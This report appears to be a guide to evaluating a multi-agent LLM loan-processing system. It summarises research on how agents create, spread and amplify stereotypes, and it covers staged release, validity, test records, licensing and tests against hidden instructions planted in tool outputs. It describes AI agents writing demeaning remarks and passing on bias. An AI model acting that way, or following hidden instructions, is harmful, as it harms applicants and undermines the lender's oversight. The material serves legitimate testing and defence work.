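Group comparisons and matched pairs measure decisions, so they miss unfair treatment that leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the lender correctly approves a loan for a 72-year-old. The assessor adds a comment that the applicant "may be confused by the online form", the reviewer repeats it, and the letter agent advises the applicant to ask a younger relative for help. A 42-year-old with the same finances also gets a loan, so the test shows no gap. But the older applicant still receives a demeaning letter, and the comment stays on file for staff to read.

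Agents can also assign people roles based on stereotypes, or settle on a skewed habit that none of them had alone. The agents' wording deserves a separate test from their opinions because it can shift even when opinions still differ. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral Llama 3.2 agents that talked to persistently biased ones came to justify their views in similar language, although some differences of opinion remained.

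### How a stereotype appears, spreads and grows

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, tracked stereotypes round by round in conversations. They took 1,100 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and 1,508 each from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One question describes an office outing for drinks and asks who got very drunk. Two answers name people from different groups, and the third is "unknown", which is always correct because the text never contains the answer.

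In the main tests, four copies of GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B answered a question alone, then read one another's answers and reasons for up to four rounds. Some agents represented the groups in the question, some represented other groups, and some had no group. Their instructions told them to cooperate, debate or compete.

The paper's three measures are calculated separately for each round:

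emergence = conversations where the first stereotyped answer appears in this round / all conversations

propagation = agents that switch to a stereotyped answer someone has already given / agents that could have switched to one

amplification = stereotyped answers in this round / stereotyped answers at the start.

In a hypothetical test, agents hold ten conversations about whether an older or a younger applicant struggled with a form. In two of them, one agent names the older applicant at the start. In three others, every agent starts with "unknown" and an agent first names the older applicant in round 1, so emergence in round 1 is 3/10, or 30%. In one of the two conversations where an agent named the older applicant at the start, two of the three remaining agents then switch to that answer. Propagation there is 2/3, or 67%. Amplification is 3/1, or threefold, because the number of agents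 naming the older applicant rises from one to three.

The paper's best-known figures are the peaks of these measures, and each has a different denominator. The "up to 70%" figure is the share of conversations that had their first stereotyped answer in a single round, in the worst setting. The "over 80% of agents" figure is a share of only those agents that could still have switched to a stereotype already in the conversation. The "more than 3×" figure compares the number of stereotyped answers with the number at the start, and comes from competing Qwen-2.5-7B agents.

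With four agents, the number of stereotyped answers can triple only in a conversation that starts with exactly one. The threefold figure also doesn't compare four agents with a single agent. Qwen working alone chose a stereotype on 64% of the BBQ questions when it represented one of the groups involved, and if the four agents had started at that rate, their stereotyped answers could not have tripled.

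For that comparison, Nguyen and colleagues use a robustness score, the share of conversations in which every agent's final answer is "unknown". The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's scores on BBQ.

| | Agents represent the groups in the question | Agents represent other groups | Agents have no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
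| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 71.8% | 86.5% |

The score is stricter for four agents than for one, because a single stereotyped answer fails the whole conversation. If four agents each had an independent 86.4% chance of ending neutral, all four would do so 56% of the time. The scores for cooperation and debate in the first column are well above 56%, so they don't show that talking made the agents more biased. The 26.7% for competition is far below 56%, which is good evidence of harm. For Llama and Qwen, even the drop under competition on BBQ could come from the stricter count.

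The last column is closest to the lender's application, whose agents don't represent anyone or compete. In that column, cooperation and debate made almost no difference. The large effects came from telling agents to speak for a social group and to win, which few business applications do.

The number of connections also mattered. In a test with five cooperating agents, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.8% when every agent could read every other agent's messages and 86.9% in a chain. Llama-3.1-70B scored 70.7% and 83.9%, respectively. The comparisons are fair because the number of agents is the same, but messages in these chains went both ways, unlike in the lender's chain.

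A system can score well on robustness even when stereotyped answers spread quickly between its agents. With a small GPT model, cooperation and debate gave better robustness scores than competition, but stereotyped answers more than doubled once they had appeared. Developers should therefore report all three measures alongside the final result.

### Preferences that no single agent has

A group can also develop a preference that its members don't have when tested alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play a naming game (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*). In each turn, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and the instructions didn't mention a wider group. Whole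 populations still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for most models.

When choosing between Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By their third game they picked M 56.3% of the time, and populations later settled on M more often than Q.

The bias came from how agents responded to their history, so a test with an empty memory can't reveal it. One agent played Q against M, then M against Q, and chose M 55% of the time in the next game. Another agent's two games were the reverse. If it had no preference between the letters, it would have chosen Q 55% of the time, but it chose M 85% of the time.

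Nobody gains or loses when a population of agents prefers the letter M, so that preference isn't unfair. A preference would be unfair if the options stood for people, or if choosing one gave somebody a worse loan, job or description. Ashery and colleagues leave norms about gender and race to future work. Their result gives developers a reason to test groups of agents for unfair conventions, but doesn't show that such conventions will form.

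Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, takes the next step with choices about people. Agents decided whether a woman or a man should get a given set of tasks, saw the others' choices and chose again. Okawa models the group's average position *m*, which runs from −1 (all choose one option) to 1 (all choose the other), as

next *m* = tanh((*λzm* + *h*) / *T*).

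Here *λ* is the strength of conformity, *z* is the number of other agents each agent sees, *h* is the agents' own leaning and *T* is the temperature, which controls randomness. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The important quantity is *λz*/*T*. If it is 2 and the agents have no leaning of their own, a chance imbalance of 0.05 grows to about 0.85 in five rounds, turning a near-even split into one of about 93% to 7%. If it is 0.5, the imbalance fades. In groups of three to ten agents, the change between these two outcomes is more gradual.

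Experiments with several models broadly followed this pattern. Low temperatures quickly locked in a biased consensus, while fewer connections between agents and a mix of models weakened it. A lender that lowers the temperature to make decisions more consistent may therefore make its agents consistently biased. Raising the temperature would be a poor remedy, because identical applicants would get different decisions more often. Removing unnecessary connections doesn't have that drawback.

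### Roles assigned by stereotype

In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) ran an early test of how agents divide work. They used GPT-4 to write 111 scenarios, each with three or four characters and as many tasks as characters. Some tasks were stereotypically male and others stereotypically female. In a school computer lab, for example, the tasks include repairing the machines and managing the sign-in sheet. Agents with only a name and a gender proposed who should do each task, discussed it for two rounds and proposed again. The bias score is the share of assignments that follow the stereotype minus the share that reverse it.

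When the agents had no private goals, discussion raised the bias score from 0.44 to 0.55 for GPT-4, from 0.53 to 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.51 to 0.52 for Mistral-7B. But GPT-4 scored 0.70 in the single-model baseline, where it assigned the tasks without agents or discussion. A developer who compared the final result with only the agents' first proposals, or only the baseline, would misjudge where the bias came from.

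These models are now old, but later work has found similar patterns. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) asked three models to choose software teams and assign tasks. The models gave clerical and supportive tasks disproportionately to candidates with she/her pronouns and to candidates from Nigeria. They often chose Nigerian candidates with technical skills for a team but then gave them non-technical work, which a test that only compared selection rates would have missed.

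An agent's stated identity can also affect how much other agents trust it. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) kept an agent's opening argument the same and changed only its stated gender or race. On average, another agent was 6.7 percentage points more likely to adopt its position when it had the most trusted identity than when it had the least trusted one. Agents tended to put less trust in those described as men or as White, and they favoured others with the same identity as their own. The lender can avoid the problem by calling its agents "intake" and "assessor" instead of giving them human names.

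### When discussion reduces bias

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested discussion as a way to reduce bias. One model answers as a member of each of two contrasting groups and as a neutral member of the public. The three personas revise their answers over several rounds, then the model drops the personas and writes a final answer. The table compares this method with an ordinary debate and a single direct answer, using Llama-3.1-8B on BBQ. A bias score of zero means the model doesn't favour stereotyped answers over their opposites.

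| Method | Accuracy, answer not in the text | Bias, answer not in the text | Accuracy, answer in the text | Bias, answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60% | 0.078 | 90% | 0.071 |
| Debate | 83% | 0.034 | 83% | 0.118 |
| Three personas | 91% | 0.028 | 88% | 0.088 |

Both kinds of discussion helped when the text didn't contain the answer. When the text did contain it, both made the model less accurate and more biased than when it answered directly. The second case is closer to the lender's work, because an applicant's documents usually contain the facts the agents need.

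Without the neutral persona, average accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and the bias score rose from 0.056 to 0.075. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that when they instructed some agents to favour a group, adding neutral agents protected the system better than any of the four other defences they tried.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues conflict less with those of Chen and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, because Chen and colleagues score one final answer, written without a persona, while Nguyen and colleagues require every agent to end neutral. Results on real decisions are also mixed. In the income task used by Madigan and colleagues, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell by 80% in the median comparison but rose by at least 63% in the worst 5% of comparisons.

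### What multiple-choice benchmarks miss

An agent that answers "unknown" to every question gets a perfect score in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but it would be useless to a lender, which has to make decisions. Including questions that do have an answer, as Chen and colleagues did, exposes this problem, but it doesn't show how an agent will write about people without a list of answers to choose from.

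Other formats can reveal more bias. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), four models, including the safety-trained GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote debates in which different groups took different roles. In English debates about terrorism, the models gave Arabs the stereotyped role between 89% and 99.5% of the time. If they had treated the five groups equally, the figure would have been about 20%.

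But a format designed to expose bias can also exaggerate it. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, argue that yes/no questions are too easy for modern models, which approve nearly everyone. They instead made each agent choose between three candidates for a benefit, such as an organ transplant or a visa, by dividing 100% between them. Preferences became more lopsided as the answers passed along a chain, and also in every other topology they tested.

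However, the study's published prompt for the first agent tells it to consider "age, race, gender, and other demographic characteristics". A lender's prompt should tell the agent not to consider these. The measure also counts any strong preference as bias, whatever the reason for it. The study is therefore better evidence that agents reinforce an early preference than that they would discriminate in ordinary use.

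In one of its examples, a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents treated three visa applicants evenly until the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first agent then favoured the youngest applicant, and later agents strengthened that preference. The lender's developer could run a similar test by adding a sentence such as "younger customers usually find online forms easier" to the guidance its agents read and checking whether the comments or letters change.

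### Testing the lender's comments and letters

The developer starts with conversations the application will have in real use. For the lender, these are the comments that agents attach to records, the reasons they give for decisions, and the letters. The developer runs each of 1,000 test loan applications twice, once with an applicant aged 72 and once with an applicant aged 42, leaving out details that would make either age implausible. Other sets vary sex, nationality or disability. The lender's test plan already permits no insulting letters. Before running the new tests, the developer adds a row that permits a small number of demeaning remarks in internal comments.

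The software saves what each agent writes. To see whether the reviewer forms a stereotype itself or picks it up from the assessor, the developer also asks the reviewer to describe the applicant before and after it reads the assessor's comment. These questions belong in a separate copy of the run, because answering them could change what the reviewer does next. If the agents hold a discussion, the developer would ask every agent before the first round and after each round.

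Suppose all the decisions are correct. In the runs with 72-year-olds, the intake agent makes the first demeaning remark in 10 cases (1% emergence) and the assessor in 30 (3%), so the number of affected cases grows fourfold between the first agent and the second. The reviewer sees all 40 remarks and repeats 28 (70% propagation), and 9 reach a letter. The runs with 42-year-olds produce only 2 remarks in total.

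Given these figures, the assessor's free-text comments are a likely cause. The developer can replace them with fixed fields and rerun the cases. To help separate the causes, the developer can also test one version that hides the assessor's comment from the reviewer and another that gives the whole job to a single agent. If the single agent writes just as many demeaning remarks, the model or its prompt is the more likely source, and rearranging the agents won't help much.

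A model judge can search for remarks like these, but both it and a developer may share the agents' stereotypes. People from the groups concerned should therefore read a sample of the comments and letters, including some that the judge passed. Older readers may notice that a letter is patronising when a younger tester thinks it is friendly. The lender should pay these readers and use invented applicants, so that the readers don't see anyone's private details. Borah and Mihalcea limited their annotators' sessions to half an hour because reading biased material can be distressing, and the same limit is sensible here.

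Reviewers should mark anything that bothers them and explain why before they use the developer's categories, which may not include the problem they have found. They shouldn't know which version of the application produced a letter. No reviewer can speak for a whole group, so the lender needs several from each. When they disagree, a majority vote would be a poor way to settle it, because if one of five older readers finds a letter insulting, some older customers probably will too. The developer should read that reviewer's explanation before deciding whether to change the letter.

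## Deciding whether to release and when to test again

The lender's developer has results on errors, attacks, bias and demeaning language, but only from tests with invented applicants. Someone has to decide whether those results are good enough to let the application handle real loans. Reid and colleagues say in their 2025 report that tests before release can't establish with confidence how a multi-agent system will behave in use. They recommend four stages, each exposing people to slightly more risk than the last.

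### Four stages from simulation to release

| Stage | At the lender | What the developer must show | What sends the application back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simplified cases, invented applicants and fake tools | The chain works from payslip to letter, and testers know which steps cause most errors | A serious error that no later step can catch |
| Sandbox | The exact version meant for release, with realistic documents and no connection to live systems | The application meets every pass mark over the planned number of cases | A missed pass mark, or an error rate well above the one in simulation |
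| Pilot | A few hundred real applications, with staff checking every letter before it goes out | Error rates match the sandbox results, and staff catch planted errors | Any leak or unapproved letter, or more errors than the sandbox results predicted |
| Monitored release | All applications, with staff checking a random sample | The pass marks still hold each month | A missed pass mark, or a new kind of failure |

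Results from one stage should agree with those from the stage before. If they don't, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before going further, even if the new results are better. A pilot may have far fewer errors than the sandbox because it received easier applications.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example of a gradual rollout. In October 2025, the government technology agency GovTech introduced two AI coding assistants. At first, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies, then to contractors.

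The lender can't train its applicants the way GovTech trained its staff, but it can begin with small loans. It can also have the agents process real applications without sending any letters, while loan officers decide the same cases as usual. Comparing the two sets of decisions would reveal errors before they affected anyone.

A pilot of a few hundred applications is mainly for checking whether the sandbox was realistic. It is too small to prove that failures are rare.

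### Five questions about the evidence

Reid and colleagues call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the conclusion people draw from it. The same result can be valid evidence for one conclusion and not for another. For example, reading two thousand payslips correctly is strong evidence that a system can read payslips, but not that it can read bank statements. Their report distinguishes five kinds of validity, each of which can be put as a question.

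- **Content validity: does the test cover the right cases?** The lender's test set might include every pay period but nobody with two jobs.
- **Construct validity: does it measure the right thing?** The share of proposals that the reviewer agrees with looks like a measure of accuracy. But two agents working from the same wrong income will agree with each other.
- **Criterion validity: do the results predict real outcomes?** The developer can run old applications through the chain and compare its decisions with ones that loan officers have since confirmed.
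- **External validity: do the results carry over to use?** An agent that reads clean scans in the sandbox may fail on payslips that applicants photograph at the kitchen table.
- **Consequential validity: what follows if the test is wrong?** If the tone test is wrong, some applicants get a rude letter. If the leak test is wrong, strangers get their bank statements, so the developer should demand stronger evidence there.

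More runs of the same test don't fix any of these problems. They only make the result more precise.

### Allowing for the gap between simulation and use

The safety factor introduced earlier is a rough allowance for poor external validity. Suppose the application wrongly approves 6 of 2,000 simulated loans, in the lender's usual mix of cases. That is a failure rate of 0.3%, or 6 cases a month. With a safety factor of 3, the lender should plan for

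0.3% × 3 × 2,000 = 18

wrong approvals a month. The 0.5% pass mark allows only 10, so a result that seemed comfortable now fails.

The factor of 3 is a judgement. Reid and colleagues recommend a small factor for a well-checked simulation of a limited task and a larger one for a complex setting, but they don't specify numbers. Sensible developers could choose 2 or 5, and so plan for 12 failures or 30. The developer should choose the factor before seeing the results, for the same reason as the pass marks. If a large enough pilot later finds a failure rate of 0.5% where the simulation found 0.3%, the lender can replace its guess with an estimate of about 1.7 for that kind of failure.

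The factor also doesn't allow for sampling error. Six failures in 2,000 cases are consistent with a true simulated rate of about 0.6%, and tripling that rate gives 36 wrong approvals a month. The factor is also a poor way to estimate failures under attack, because a determined attacker can raise the success rate far more than threefold, as the US AI Safety Institute's testers did.

### The lender's decision

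Before the final sandbox tests, the developer made two of the repairs discussed earlier, adding a required field for the pay period and an ordinary program that checks affordability. These are the results:

| Hazard | Sandbox result | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 0 in 2,000 cases for each pay period | At most 0.5% in each group | Pass |
| Approvals of loans that applicants can't afford | 6 in 2,000 cases | At most 0.5% | Fail, after the safety factor |
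| Letters that contradict the decision | 0 in 6,000 | 0 | Pass |
| Letters that expose someone else's details | 0 in 6,000 | 0 | Pass |
| Hidden instructions that take effect | 0 in 100 attempts; the plan required 300 | 0 | Undecided |
| Different treatment by sex | In 4,000 matched pairs, staff referrals were 3 points more common for women | Net difference below 1 point | Fail |
| Insulting letters | 0 in 1,000 letters that people read | 0 | Pass |
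| Flagged cases where a letter goes out without approval | 0 in 300 | 0 | Pass |
| Errors that staff miss in flagged cases | Not yet measured | Staff catch at least 95% | Test in the pilot |

The first row passes narrowly. After 2,000 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, and three times that is 0.45%. If the developer had stopped at 600 clean cases, the same calculation would have given 1.5%.

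The bias result is a side effect of a repair. The assessor still treats women more harshly, but when it refuses an applicant without justification, the program now reaches a different result and sends the case to staff. Women therefore get the right decision but wait longer for it. If half of the lender's 2,000 applicants are women, about 30 extra women a month have to wait for a loan officer. The interval for the difference is about 2 to 4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

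The hidden-instructions test stays undecided until the team has made the other 200 attempts and given testers time to adapt their attacks. None of the first 100 attempts succeeded, but that result is consistent with an attack success rate of almost 3%. Accepting a pass after any number of attempts would also give teams a reason to test less.

The lender has four options. It can't justify a full release, because two tests have failed and one is unfinished.

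Restriction means using the application only where the evidence supports it. The wrong approvals occur when the intake agent records bonuses as regular pay. Because the agent doesn't recognise these bonuses, it can't be relied on to refer the applications that contain them. The lender could instead have staff decide any application whose last three payslips show different amounts. But people who work irregular shifts, such as many care workers, would then wait longer than people on a fixed salary, so the developer would have to compare waiting times between groups before adopting the restriction.

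Repairing the bias is the right choice. Earlier tests showed that most of it comes from the assessor seeing the applicant's name, so the developer can replace the name with a case number. Testing about 4,000 new matched pairs would then show whether the difference has fallen below 1 point, provided little of it remains.

Abandoning the application makes sense if repairs keep failing, or if staff have to review so many cases that the agents save no work. READY, by Chatrath and colleagues, turns this decision into a formal test. It looks for the cheapest rule for sending cases to people that reaches the required reliability. If no rule does, the evidence doesn't support deployment at that level of reliability. If it finds one, the developer freezes the rule and tests it on cases that weren't used to choose it.

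The lender decides to repair the assessor, finish the attack tests, and then run a pilot in which staff decide every application that includes uneven payslips. No real applicant should enter the pilot until the first two steps are complete and the developer has rerun the tests that the repair affects.

### Failures that close supervision hides

Suppose the pilot covers 500 applications, the agents get 10 wrong, and staff correct all 10. Every applicant receives a correct letter, so the pilot looks like a complete success. After release, staff will see only the cases the system flags. If it doesn't flag these errors, the same 2% error rate would produce 40 wrong letters a month. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that pilots supervised more heavily than the eventual release can hide coordination problems in this way.

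The developer should therefore save each decision before any person changes it and score that version. In the last weeks of the pilot, the regular staff can go back to reviewing only flagged cases while a second group checks every letter and holds back the wrong ones. This tests how the application and its normal level of supervision perform together, without harming applicants.

It is harder to tell whether staff are really checking. IMDA suggests recording how often people override an agent and how long they take to review its work. A low override rate may mean staff approve everything, and very quick reviews may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it is usually right. Neither number is conclusive, since staff also override little when the application makes few mistakes.

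Planted errors show whether staff override few cases because there are few errors or because they miss them. If 5% of the cases in the queue contain a planted error and staff override only 1% of all cases, they have missed at least four out of five planted errors. The planted cases should use invented applicants, and the mail service should block letters to them.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person and watching how long cases wait in the queue. When the load goes over the limit, the lender should slow the system down or add reviewers. They also suggest giving reviewers completed cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened, which evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. A loan officer who can't find the payslip behind an income figure probably wasn't checking it. Staff should also decide some loan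 applications without the agents, so they don't lose the skill of judging a loan.

### Changes that require new tests

A pass applies only to the version that the developer tested and the conditions it was tested for.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| An agent's model | All of them, with new adaptive attacks, because testers developed the old ones against the old model |
| A prompt | The fixed test cases for every hazard, plus the matched pairs and hidden instructions |
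| A tool, or its description | Faults in that tool, hidden instructions in its output, data leaks, and complete runs |
| A permission | Unauthorised actions, data leaks, and attempts to break out of the agent's limits |
| The topology | Complete runs, errors that spread between agents, leaks, group comparisons, and the single-agent baseline |
| The users | New cases that represent them, error rates for each group, and attacks that the new users could carry out |

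The last row covers self-employed applicants, applicants in another country, and people who send a personal AI agent to fill in the form. Applicants like these could make new tests necessary even if the lender hasn't changed its software. IMDA also lists business changes, legal changes and a drop in performance as reasons for a review. An incident should also prompt a review, as should a notice that the model's supplier will soon retire the tested version.

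IMDA says that a minor change, such as a prompt refinement, may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one. If "light" refers to the number of people who must approve the change, this is compatible with Reid and colleagues' warning that a reworded prompt makes a different agent. Running 2,000 automated cases overnight costs little, so the lender has little reason to skip them. IMDA also says that changes affecting high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment, and a new assessor prompt at a lender could well be such a change.

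If the developer keeps adjusting the prompts until the application passes the same 2,000 cases, the result is little evidence of how it will handle new ones. The fixed set is useful for spotting when a change has suddenly made the application worse, but the final test before each release needs fresh cases.

### The test record and who should be independent

A stranger should be able to rebuild the tested application from the record and see why the lender released it. The record therefore needs:

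- the exact versions of the models, prompts, tools, permissions and topology
- the pass marks, who signed them and when, and any later changes
- the test cases, the number of runs, and every failure, including crashes
- the wording of any model judge's instructions and the results of its calibration
- the safety factors and the reasons for choosing them
- the rule for sending cases to staff, and how much work it creates
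- the hazards that nobody tested, and the conditions under which the results apply
- the decision, the name of the person who made it, and any objections

Several of these items come from the "deployment profile" that Chatrath and colleagues recommend for each system. The profile also includes operating cost. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of failed runs.

The record also has to include failed versions, because anyone who sees only the successful test would have no reason to doubt it. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing an application that should fail. If the developer tries 20 unacceptable versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

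A red team attacks the application to find its weaknesses, and doing this well may delay a launch that the product team wants on time. Reid and colleagues advise making the red team independent of the developers, or at least rewarding it for serious testing. The lender should apply the same advice to the person who approves the release, the people who prepare the final test cases and planted errors, and those who label letters for calibration. A small lender can use staff from another department or hire an outside tester for the riskiest parts. Each agent also needs a named owner who is responsible for it after release.

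### What official guidance asks for

IMDA's framework is the closest official match to the tests in the lender's plan. It recommends testing whole workflows, as well as agents individually and together, in realistic conditions and with repeated runs. It also recommends checking whether agents complete the task, follow the rules, use the right tools correctly and cope with errors. Its advice on testing gives no pass marks or sample sizes.

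It does recommend human approval for final decisions in high-risk fields and for actions that can't be undone, such as sending communications. The lender's plan to send unflagged refusals automatically would be hard to reconcile with this recommendation. A more cautious plan would let the agents approve loans but have a loan officer confirm every refusal.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) goes into more detail on test methods, including group comparisons and matched pairs for bias. It mainly covers applications that generate text, such as question-answering systems. It says each organisation must set its own thresholds rather than rely on a universal baseline. It recommends no standard benchmark for bias in decisions or for data leaks, because both depend too much on the application.

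In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on how to measure. One draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to get valid and reproducible results from benchmark tests of language models. A second draft, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing custom assessments of AI systems, including agentic ones. NIST took comments on the second draft until October 6, 2026. The lender could use the four-stage method to organise its plan, but would still have to choose the hazards and pass marks itself.

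After an incident, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is more useful. The three US agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them. One of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. Before switching the letter agent back on, the lender would therefore show that the mail service blocks misdirected letters.

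All of this guidance is advisory. Conventus Law describes Singapore's framework as an addition to the country's non-binding frameworks, and the US agencies call their incident practices voluntary. Such guidance can become binding if a contract requires it or a regulator adopts it. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work on standards for agents may influence procurement requirements and what supervisors expect of regulated businesses. The lender's existing legal duties, such as those on discrimination and personal data, apply whichever guidance it follows.

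### Whether testing can justify release at all

Reid and colleagues recommend these tests, but write in their 2026 report that current methods use simplified simulations and leave "a wide validity gap" between the tests and real use. The number of possible situations multiplies with each added agent, and the agents adapt to one another. Reid and colleagues say this undermines judgements about whether a system is fit for purpose. If so, a pass is a weak reason to let the system make decisions that could seriously harm someone. Close supervision doesn't fully solve this problem, because agents can produce work faster than people can check it.

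One reply is that the developer doesn't have to rely on tests alone. Reid and colleagues recommend controlling what agents can do instead of trying to perfect their reasoning. For example, a mail service that rejects the wrong address keeps a letter from going there, however badly the letter agent reasoned. They also raise the possibility of agents submitting each plan for approval, so that nobody has to approve in advance everything an agent might do. Keeping the old process also has drawbacks, since loan officers make mistakes too and applicants may wait longer for an answer.

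This reply is convincing for most of what the lender does. The lender can find and reverse a wrong refusal, and an ordinary program can block a misdirected bank statement. The reply is much weaker for a group of agents that adjusts hospital patients' drug doses without asking anyone. A fatal mistake might be too rare to show up in testing, no simple program could recognise every dangerous dose, and even a small pilot would put patients at risk. Those agents could still suggest doses for a clinician to approve, but only if tests with planted errors show that clinicians catch the dangerous errors on an ordinary shift.

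## What licences and research-only labels permit and what they leave to the developer

An application can pass every test and still contain a part that the lender has no right to use. Permission to use a part is also not a promise that it works, and developers easily confuse the two because a project's files often mix four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of rights | The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software | Gives permission that the developer wouldn't otherwise have |
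| Binding restriction | The CC BY-NC 4.0 licence allows only non-commercial use | Leaves other uses without permission, so they may infringe copyright |
| Disclaimer | The software comes "as is" | Promises nothing about quality and tries to exclude the maker's liability |
| Statement of intended use | AutoGen is for "research purposes" | Warns the developer, but normally doesn't withdraw the permission |

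### MIT and Apache 2.0

Without a licence, copyright generally prevents anyone but the owner from copying or changing software. Microsoft's transparency note for the web-browsing agent *Magentic-UI* reprints the MIT licence, which lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", including by modifying it and selling copies. The only condition is that every copy, or substantial part of one, must include the copyright notice and licence text.

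The rest of the MIT licence is a disclaimer. The makers don't promise that the software is of ordinary commercial quality, that it suits any particular purpose, or that it doesn't infringe other people's intellectual property. They also exclude liability for damages, although whether the exclusion holds against an applicant who never agreed to the licence is a separate legal question.

Apache 2.0 grants similar rights in more detail. Anyone who passes the software on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Contributors license any of their patents that their contributions would infringe. Users lose this patent licence if they sue claiming that the software infringes a patent.

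Apache 2.0 also makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate for them. A developer who picks a framework with no research-only label therefore has the same responsibility as one who picks AutoGen. The licence allows companies to sell support or a warranty on their own behalf, so the lender could buy assurances that the licence itself doesn't provide.

The lender can easily meet the notice conditions because it runs the application on its own servers and gives nobody else a copy. If it started selling the application to other lenders, it would have to include the notices.

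### Permissive labels with no licence attached

A label such as "MIT" on a download page is not the licence itself. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked how often datasets, models and applications with such labels include the full licence text and a copyright notice. They traced datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, to the models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub, keeping only the chains in which every part had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label.

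Only 2.3% of 1,015 datasets and 3.2% of 4,077 models had both, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications. The page for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that compares the meaning of texts, has an Apache 2.0 label but lacks the full licence text, even though 907 applications in the study use the model.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that missing documents can put users outside the licence. They cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which a US court treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright law, and a 2024 case in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of another open-source licence. They say they are not lawyers and don't decide whether any particular use is lawful.

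The risk from a missing licence file is probably smaller than those cases suggest. An owner who publicly labels a model "MIT" would have trouble suing someone for relying on that label. The risk is greater when the uploader doesn't own the model, because they can't grant permission to use it, whatever the label.

Jewitt and colleagues also found that even when a model had complete documents, only 5.75% of the links from models to applications preserved its copyright notice. This result may overstate how often developers breach the licence, because the study identified applications by finding code that loads a model by name. Many of these applications may download the model from Hugging Face when they start, so their developers never pass on a copy and the requirement to preserve the notice may not apply.

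### Licences that forbid some uses

CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence often used for datasets, allows copying and adaptation with credit to the creator, but only for non-commercial purposes. The restriction depends more on the purpose of the use than on who the user is, so a lender can't avoid it by having a university partner train its intake agent.

Short descriptions of licences can be wrong. The documentation for *SpokenWOZ* (2023), a dataset of spoken conversations, lists the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0 but also requires users to license adapted material on identical terms, which is a condition of CC BY-NC-SA. The developer should read the licence itself and ask the owner about any conflict with the documentation.

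Some research-only terms are binding. One Microsoft research licence allows use "solely for non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes", and anyone who uses the materials accepts its terms. Models in the same family can have different terms. According to *APEX-Searcher* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an Apache 2.0 licence, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has a research licence, and commercial use requires a separate licence.

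Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) restrict what people do with a model rather than whether they make money from it. Jewitt and colleagues give surveillance and generating misinformation as examples of forbidden uses. One well-known version, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The licence forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights or create a binding obligation, and it requires anyone who distributes the model to pass on the restrictions.

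A language model with that clause would be a poor choice for the lender, because a loan agreement is a binding obligation and, in the lender's original design, no person sees an approval unless it is flagged. Having a loan officer decide every case would probably solve the problem, but only if the officer judges each case rather than simply accepting the system's decision. A developer who checked only whether the licence allows commercial use would have missed the clause.

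### AutoGen and Agent Framework

The MIT licence on *AutoGen*'s code allows downstream use without further evaluation, although a notice in the FAQ sounds like a prohibition on such use. In another FAQ, Microsoft says it will keep using MIT, which it calls "the most permissive license". Microsoft has a binding research-only licence and didn't use it for *AutoGen*, which is good evidence that the notice is a warning.

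Other parts of AutoGen's documentation also assume that people will build products. The FAQ lists chat applications for end users as an intended use. The README, the introductory file in the code repository, warns that AutoGen Studio, a no-code tool for building workflows, isn't ready for production. The same passage encourages developers to build their own applications with the framework and add the authentication and security that deployed products need.

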